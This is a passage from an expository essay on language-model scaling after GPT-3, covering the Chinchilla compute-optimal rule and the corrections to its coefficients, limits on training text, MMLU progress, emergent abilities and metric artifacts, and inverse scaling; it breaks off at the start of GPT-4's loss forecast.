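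Executives may have needed to see a product with millions of users, because benchmark scores and falling loss had not persuaded them. In 2020 Branwen asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into a space race. None did so publicly. In later notes on *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen gave that role to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, yet its popularity panicked the large companies. This fits Jones's complaint that people with budgets were hard to persuade.

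### OpenAI's own delay

The belief explanation fits OpenAI least well. Branwen described it as the only laboratory that fully believed in scaling, yet it did not publish a much larger model from 2020 through 2022 either. In mid-2021 Branwen attributed the delay to OpenAI's new business of selling access to GPT-3, which had opened to selected customers a year earlier.

In 2020, Branwen had instead described selling GPT-3 as a way to pay for its successor. On this view, OpenAI had no patron as rich as Google, so it had set up a company that could take investment and earn money, and it would spend both on more compute. A new business can use up engineers' time and chips in the short run and still pay for a larger model later.

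Later events support the earlier view. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that it had finished training the model in August 2022. GPT-4 used over 30 times GPT-3's compute, and a project of that size needs many months of preparation, so OpenAI must have been working on it by early 2022 at the latest. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had already started when Branwen accused it of resting on its laurels.

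OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3 too. Cottier quotes a senior member of the company who said the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out". Cottier's rough guess is that training ended seven months before publication, around October 2019. If so, GPT-4 finished training almost three years after GPT-3, which is about as long as the gap between their publications. That is long enough for both a real pause and a long period of preparation.

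The pace was also not unusually slow. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. Jones mentioned that the compute of the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.5 months, mostly because developers were spending more. Even if that had continued, a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 would have taken 23 months, until April 2022. The compute of notable models had doubled more slowly on average since the early 2010s, about every six months, and at that rate the increase would have taken until September 2023. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, so the next large step might reasonably have come even later.

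From GPT-3 to PaLM, the compute of the largest published dense model grew eightfold in 23 months, doubling every 7.7 months, which was slightly slower than the average. Jones had expected the whole industry to jump far ahead of its usual pace at once, and much of the apparent pause is the difference between that expectation and ordinary growth.

GPT-4 also makes the lack of announcements in those years weaker evidence that no laboratory was training a larger model. In May 2022, less than four months before GPT-4 finished training, Branwen predicted from published work that PaLM would remain the dense model with the most parameters. In January 2023, Patel was still writing about the techniques that OpenAI "will use in GPT 4", five months after the company had finished training it.

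## The Chinchilla result of 2022, smaller models trained on more text

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest language models of the previous two years had far too many parameters for the amount of text they had trained on. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in training compute into parameters rather than training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

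The result came out weeks before Google published PaLM, so it cannot explain why nobody trained a much larger model in 2020 or 2021. But it gave laboratories a strong reason not to build dense models with trillions of parameters, even once they could afford to.

### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training text.

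In one method, the researchers trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They then used the loss curves to find which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.

In another experiment, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used each one to train models of many sizes. The smallest models had too few parameters to use all their text well, and the largest ran out of compute after too little text. On a graph of loss against model size, the results for each budget therefore formed a valley, with the best size at its lowest point.

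The last method was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all the runs. The three methods gave similar answers:

| Method | Best number of parameters grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing loss curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitting a formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

The second method also gave an exponent for parameters of 0.50 on a different collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code, so the result did not depend on one set of text. However, the largest of the nine budgets was about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, so any advice for models of GPT-3's size was an extrapolation.

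### The formula and the rule of 20 tokens

The formula predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term.

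The best split follows from a simple trade. Because compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who adds 1% to the parameters must give up about 1% of the tokens. This lowers the second term by about α percent of its value and raises the third by about β percent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α and β are nearly equal, the two terms must stay nearly equal, so parameters and tokens must grow together. In general, the best number of parameters grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

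In practice, people remember the result as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best number of parameters is

N = √(C/120).

The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense, which leaves out the cost of running the model.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

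Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Test (percent correct) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion |
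|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Winogrande, no examples | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 72.3 | 61.3 | 71.2 | – |

MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of them, equally well in two and worse in four. Its average score also beat 63.4%, which a group of forecasters had expected to be the best score by June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks.

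Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in some subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic. But it did better in school mathematics, so the results do not show that extra text helps only with facts.

Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with only roughly equal compute, and by different methods. By the formula 6ND, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³, a difference of about 17%. Hoffmann and colleagues counted in more detail and got 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, which nearly closes the gap. For Chinchilla, they also changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training. When they tried both set-ups on a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's was clearly better, so some of the improvement over Gopher came from better training methods.

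A model trained on more text is also more likely to have already seen the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the tests of plain text prediction. They also admitted that they had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test with a quarter of the parameters. Parameter count had been the usual measure of progress since GPT-3, but after Chinchilla it was a poor guide to a model's ability.

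### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this schedule for runs of about 130 billion tokens, then used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

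Two later studies tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the difference.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed instead to the embeddings, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter counts. Kaplan and colleagues used many models with only around 10 million parameters outside the embeddings. At that size, with the vocabulary Hoffmann and colleagues used, embeddings make up about half of all parameters.

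Pearce and Song checked whether this could produce the wrong exponent. They simulated 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count and fitted a power law, the exponent for parameters was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published coefficients they used. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with up to 4.6 million parameters, and the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

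In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment more directly. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with settings close to Kaplan and colleagues' and then added corrections one at a time. The table gives the exponent for parameters on two collections of web text.

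| Method, with each correction added to those above | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Settings close to those of 2020 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Tune the optimizer separately for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for each vocabulary entry. Leaving it out had understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

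The warm-up was the same length for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models often needed less text than that in total, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to finish it. This made their best amount of text look larger than it was. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to rise only slowly with compute, and the best number of parameters seemed to rise quickly.

Small models also did badly because every model processed about half a million tokens per update, so a small compute budget allowed only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for this afterwards, which is why they published an exponent of 0.73 instead of the 0.88 they had first measured.

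Porian and colleagues also matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. This lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. They reached about 0.50 without any decay.

The two studies differ on how much the method of counting parameters matters. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it is enough on its own to produce roughly the published exponent of 0.73. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, which start from the higher, unadjusted exponent, counting the last layer closes between two-fifths and half of the gap. The studies agree that the mistake came from small models. Practices that made little difference at a billion parameters had distorted the results at a few million, and Kaplan and colleagues had extended the resulting line to models a hundred thousand times larger.

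### The faulty coefficients and later revisions

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake, in their third method. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's compute, these values imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. For a trillion-parameter model, the paper's own estimates were 21 trillion tokens by the first method and 94 trillion by the third.

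Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph, working out each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The coefficients published by Hoffmann and colleagues fitted these runs badly. One reason was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other was that their fitting program had stopped too early, as one of their paper's lead authors later confirmed.

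The error had left a visible clue. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would need about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for parameters and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The correction therefore strengthened the main result, but others had already used the faulty values. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* mentions several cases, including nostalgebraist's popular post *chinchilla's wild implications*, which warned that developers might run out of text.

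Later research has made the rule less exact but has not overturned it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reports that every choice it examined in the fitting procedure changed the final law. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results survive sizeable errors in the parameter counts. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a study by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabola fits used in the fixed-budget method.

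According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), a scaling law fitted only to training runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters predicts results at other ratios less reliably.

*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but it was barely better on the most distant predictions in that set.

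The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that other researchers confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, but that one team found that higher-quality text called for fewer tokens per parameter. Twenty tokens per parameter is a good round number for comparing models, but a developer planning a very expensive run would measure the ratio again.

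### GPT-3 and its hundredfold successor under the new rule

GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the rule, the best number of parameters for that compute is

√(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) = 51 billion,

with 20 times as many tokens, or about 1 trillion. GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters and less than a third of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' fit had called for a model even larger than GPT-3.

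The same calculation for other models of the period gives the following sizes.

| Model | Actual parameters | Actual tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameters under the rule | Tokens under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion | 1.7 trillion |
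| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion | 2.9 trillion |

With PaLM's compute, Google would have done best to train a model smaller than GPT-3.

Under the 2020 advice, a model trained with a hundred times GPT-3's compute (3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would have about 5 trillion parameters and use 1 trillion tokens. Under the new rule, it would have about 510 billion parameters, just under three times as many as GPT-3, and use 10 trillion tokens. The increase is so small because the best size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes the best model only ten times larger, and because GPT-3 was already too large for its own compute.

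Besiroglu and colleagues' formula shows how much the choice would have mattered.

| Training run | Loss due to limited parameters | Loss due to limited text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| GPT-3's compute under the new rule | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |
| 100 times the compute, advice of 2020 | 0.018 | 0.084 | 1.919 |
| 100 times the compute, new rule | 0.041 | 0.036 | 1.894 |

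(These losses are not comparable with the 1.73 nats on GPT-3's own curve, because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer.)

By this formula, GPT-3's limited training text added more than twice as much to its loss as its limited size did. With the same text, even an infinite number of parameters would have lowered the loss by only 0.059 nats.

These small differences in total loss correspond to large differences in compute. Under the new rule, a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute. The waste is much greater for the hundredfold run, because the 2020 advice drifts further from the best split as budgets grow. A hundredfold run that followed that advice would have done no better than a well-planned run with about 21 times GPT-3's compute. At the rental prices behind the earlier estimate of $105 million, it would have wasted more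 than $80 million. The resulting model would also have cost about ten times as much to run as one designed under the new rule.

These figures extend the formula well beyond the experiments it is based on, and the formula may understate the benefit of more text. It predicts that Chinchilla's loss is 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but the actual difference was 3.5% on a collection of web pages used to test both models. Chinchilla's better training methods might explain the rest of the difference.

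Meta later planned a real run of nearly this size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at several compute budgets and fitted their own scaling law to the results. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's compute, the optimum under this law was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues had already warned that they might still be overestimating the best size of large models, because their data curved slightly at high budgets.

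Anyone who had rushed to build Jones's hundredfold model in 2020 would probably have made it too large and trained it on too little text, so the industry lost less by waiting than Jones and Branwen supposed.

### From a limit on size to a limit on text

Under the 2020 advice, the hard part of a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute was handling 5 trillion parameters. The new rule reduced the model to about the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA had already trained. The harder problem was now finding 10 trillion tokens of text, 13 times as much as Google had used for PaLM. Chinchilla's training had already repeated parts of its dataset, including Wikipedia, which it went through 3.4 times.

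Very large models also became much more expensive to train properly. Lohn estimated in 2023 that a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $25 million under the earlier trend and $650 million under the Chinchilla rule. The $650 million model would be far more capable, but a laboratory with $25 million would do better to train a smaller model.

In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, the kind they usually chose for training rather than everything on the web, before 2026. They stressed that the projection assumed no major progress in using data efficiently, and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%.

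A later estimate was much higher. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024) put the text on the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the main source of GPT-3's text, had about 130 trillion. Researchers had meanwhile found that carefully filtered web pages could work better for training than hand-picked sources, so they counted much more of the web as usable.

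Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to keep after duplicates are removed. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which counts in the estimate as having up to five times as much text. Adjusting the raw figure for both gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

| Training run | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of the effective stock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's compute | 1 trillion | 0.3% |
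| 100 times GPT-3's compute | 10 trillion | 2.6% |
| A dense model with 5 trillion parameters | 100 trillion | 25% |
| A dense model with 10 trillion parameters | 200 trillion | 50% |

There was enough text for a hundredfold successor to GPT-3, although someone still had to collect and filter it. By 2024 the largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, and Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. But training one of the dense 10-trillion-parameter models that Branwen had imagined in 2020 would, under the new rule, take half the effective stock of text and about 38,000 times GPT-3's compute.

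Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or earlier if they trained models on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires. Training a model on the whole stock at that ratio would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 50 times the estimated figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Scaling could also continue after public human text runs out, because developers can train on images or on text written by other models. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. Such text works well in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but the evidence was mixed for ordinary prose. Repeated training on a model's own output can also make its writing more uniform and less realistic. Private messages and closed social networks contain several times as much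 text as the indexed web, but using them would violate people's privacy and, by the same estimate, delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### Branwen's prediction that dense models had peaked

Branwen, who in 2020 had looked forward to models with trillions of parameters, responded to the new rule within two months. One forecast in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022 for the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, begins "Parameter scaling halts". Branwen predicted that PaLM would be "the high-water mark for dense Transformer parameter-count", and that later models of about the same size would train on enough text to make full use of their parameters and would show new abilities.

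Branwen did not regard this as a defeat for the scaling hypothesis, though Branwen's view of where the extra compute should go had changed. In the essay, Branwen insisted that "the curves have not bent" and that more compute was still bringing better models. By Branwen's account, many researchers in 2020 had mocked GPT-3 as a waste of money for modest gains in test scores. Two years later, Branwen complained, they found it too obvious to be interesting that a larger model with more data did better.

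The prediction has held up well for models with published sizes. In December 2023, Lohn still listed PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest publicly known dense models. A year later, Erdil wrote in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) that the largest leading models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had around 400 billion parameters. He listed the change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's as one of several causes of the smaller sizes, and noted that it could shrink models only once.

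*52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes one literal exception, Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model with 1.08 trillion parameters, about twice as many as PaLM. The team lacked the compute to train it from scratch, so they trained a model with 52 billion parameters and then enlarged it twice, copying existing layers and phasing in new parameters.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP, by 6ND) |
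|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 52.85 billion | 2.0 trillion | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| First enlargement | 102.3 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Full size | 1.08 trillion | 15.7 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ |

The model broke PaLM's record for size but was not fully trained. At full size, it trained on 15.7 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule would call for almost 22 trillion. Its total training compute was about three times GPT-3's. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to run a full set of benchmark tests, so nobody knows whether the extra parameters made it better.

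Many developers no longer publish their parameter counts, so a larger dense model could exist without public knowledge. The prediction was only about dense models, so mixture-of-experts models do not contradict it. Branwen had long dismissed mixture-of-experts models, but thought in 2022 that they might "finally start to be genuinely useful".

Llama 3.1 405B comes closest to the fully trained, PaLM-sized model that Branwen expected. It has three-quarters of PaLM's parameters and was trained on about 19 times as much text. Meta let anyone download it, whereas Branwen had expected that very few people could experiment with such a model.

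## Whether ability rose steadily with scale after GPT-3

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users care about what the model can do. MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, is the easiest way to follow ability after GPT-3 because most of the leading models up to GPT-4 have scores on it.

### MMLU from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, presented 15,908 multiple-choice questions that students had collected from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25%. Non-specialists on a crowdwork site averaged 34.5%. Using real exam results for some subjects and educated guesses for others, the researchers estimated that experts would average 89.8%.

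| Model | Published | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 2020 | 0.07 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 1.6 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.9 | 67.6 |
| U-PaLM | 2022 | about 8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | over 30 | 86.4 |

U-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained a little further. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists U-PaLM's score as the best for any outside model given only examples of the task, so the original PaLM cannot have scored higher.

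The scores rise with compute, but very unevenly. The versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, and only the full model did clearly better. DeepMind then gained 16 points with Gopher, using 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, and almost 8 more with Chinchilla. Google used over four times Chinchilla's compute on PaLM and gained about 3 points.

Size explains little of Gopher's lead over GPT-3. Both models trained on 300 billion tokens, and Gopher's extra parameters should have lowered the loss by less than half a percent, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. The training text is a more likely cause. Rae and colleagues filtered Gopher's text for quality, chose the mix of sources that gave the best test results, and took 27% of the text from books, compared with 16% for GPT-3.

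Models needed both size and good text to do well. On RACE-h, a set of reading exams for high-school pupils, Gopher scored 71.6%, while a model with 7.1 billion parameters trained on the same text scored 30.6%. Megatron-Turing NLG, which had almost twice as many parameters as Gopher but was trained on worse text, scored 47.9%.

GPT-4 scored 3.4 points below the estimate for human experts on MMLU. OpenAI also tested it on exams written for people and compared its scores with those of GPT-3.5, the previous generation.

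| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| SAT maths (out of 800) | 590 | 700 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 12 maths contest (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| AMC 10 maths contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Hard LeetCode programming problems (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test-takers on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom tenth. GPT-4 did not improve on GPT-3.5 in English literature, and it did worse on the AMC 10 than on the AMC 12, which is for older students. A single average such as MMLU does not show this unevenness.

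MMLU is now of little use for comparing leading models because GPT-4 already scored above 86%, which left later models little room to improve. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and models released in 2026 score far above GPT-4 on it.

### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MMLU, organised a contest in 2021 with prizes for predicting the best scores on MMLU and other benchmarks. According to Rae and colleagues, 73 people took part in the MMLU forecast. In September 2021 their average prediction was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023.

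Both predictions were too low. Gopher beat the first six months early, and Chinchilla beat the second 15 months early. By June 2023 the best score was at least GPT-4's 86.4%, 23 points above the second prediction.

The first forecast missed partly because of secrecy. The forecasters were working from public scores below 50%, although DeepMind had finished training Gopher nine months earlier and had not yet published it. Secrecy does not explain the second miss, because OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-4. The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points between June 2022 and June 2023, and the actual gain was more than twice that.

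### Where size helped least

Rae and colleagues trained a family of models on the same text and the same number of tokens, so differences between them show the effect of size. On each of 152 tasks, they compared the score of Gopher, the largest model, with the best score among the five smaller ones, which had up to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher on 79 tasks, up to 25% higher on another 57, and the same or lower on the remaining 16.

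Scale improved results most in medicine, science, the social sciences and the humanities. In a test of recognising figures of speech, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 52.7%. Scale helped least in mathematics, logic and common sense, though the smaller models were already good at common sense, which partly explains the small gain there. Gopher did worse than a smaller model in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

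In the fact-checking tests, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those that came with too little evidence to judge. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply.

Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-3. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical, and most involved calculation. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Both findings fit Branwen's later view that a model memorises many facts before reasoning becomes worth learning.

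GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining and prompted it to work step by step, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from size.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

The pattern on MMLU, where scores stayed flat across the smaller GPT-3 models and then jumped, turned out to be common. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

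| Task | First model in its family to do clearly better than chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA 68B (Google) | about 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

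The two arithmetic rows show that an ability does not appear at a fixed size, since LaMDA needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 for arithmetic. Wei and colleagues pointed out that better training text might also lower the threshold.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes PaLM's scores as making "discontinuous jumps" on logical and multi-step tasks. PaLM's accuracy also jumped on WiC, where GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because it reads only from left to right. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy rose well above chance between the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the full model, which used nearly nine times as much. PaLM also reads from left to right, so more scale was enough to improve accuracy without changing how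 the model reads.

That result was encouraging for anyone who hoped that still larger models would overcome other failures. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the biggest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and regarded these as the best candidates for future emergence. But if abilities appear without warning, a laboratory cannot know in advance what a larger model will be able to do, including what harm it could cause.

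### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change.

Exact match, the main example of such a metric, gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* tokens of an answer right with probability *p*ⁿ.

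| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5-token answer | Exact match, 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% |

On the 20-token answers, models with per-token accuracies of 60%, 80% and 99% would score about 0%, 1% and 82%. The last model would seem to have gained a new ability if a researcher had only these three. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about formulas of this kind, that the jump appears when there are few points on the curve.

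Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring methods explained the sudden jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks with such jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models that still scored near zero or chance. But they thought scoring could be only part of the explanation, because many of the jumps occurred on tasks where the model only has to pick an option.

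Each MMLU answer is a single letter, so the model doesn't have to get a long chain of tokens right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether the jump in MMLU performance would disappear under continuous scoring. Its measures included the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, while one that gives the right option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12.

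Both measures still hardly changed until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. The study therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with lower loss have but models with higher loss lack.

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic seems to have come partly from all-or-nothing scoring and partly from a real gain in ability. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from less than 10% to about 80% with one step up in model size. If the model had to get three digits right independently, its accuracy per digit rose from less than about 46% to about 93%, which is a smaller gain but still a large one.

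Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers could often have predicted a sudden rise in exact-match scores by measuring something smoother. They did not say that researchers should stop using exact match. A sum with most of the digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct answer, so a sudden rise in exact answers is a real change in what the model can be used for.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

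Some scores fell as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected tasks on which this happened. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model is given a description of a bet and its result and must judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The right answer depends on the odds, but the result can mislead the model.

According to OpenAI, larger models in the GPT-3 series did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Other researchers had recently found the same kind of reversal on tasks from the contest and called it U-shaped scaling, because accuracy first falls with size and then recovers.

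TruthfulQA is another example. It used questions designed to trip up GPT-3, and larger models from several families, including GPT-3's, did worse on them than smaller ones. Rae and colleagues found the opposite in their own models, whose scores improved from 1.4 billion parameters to 280 billion. A falling score in one family of models is therefore weak evidence that scores will keep falling with scale. These reversals also make forecasting harder, since a linear extrapolation from the early results would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

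### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The strongest evidence that scaling is predictable comes from GPT-4. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same methods and fitted this curve to their losses:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

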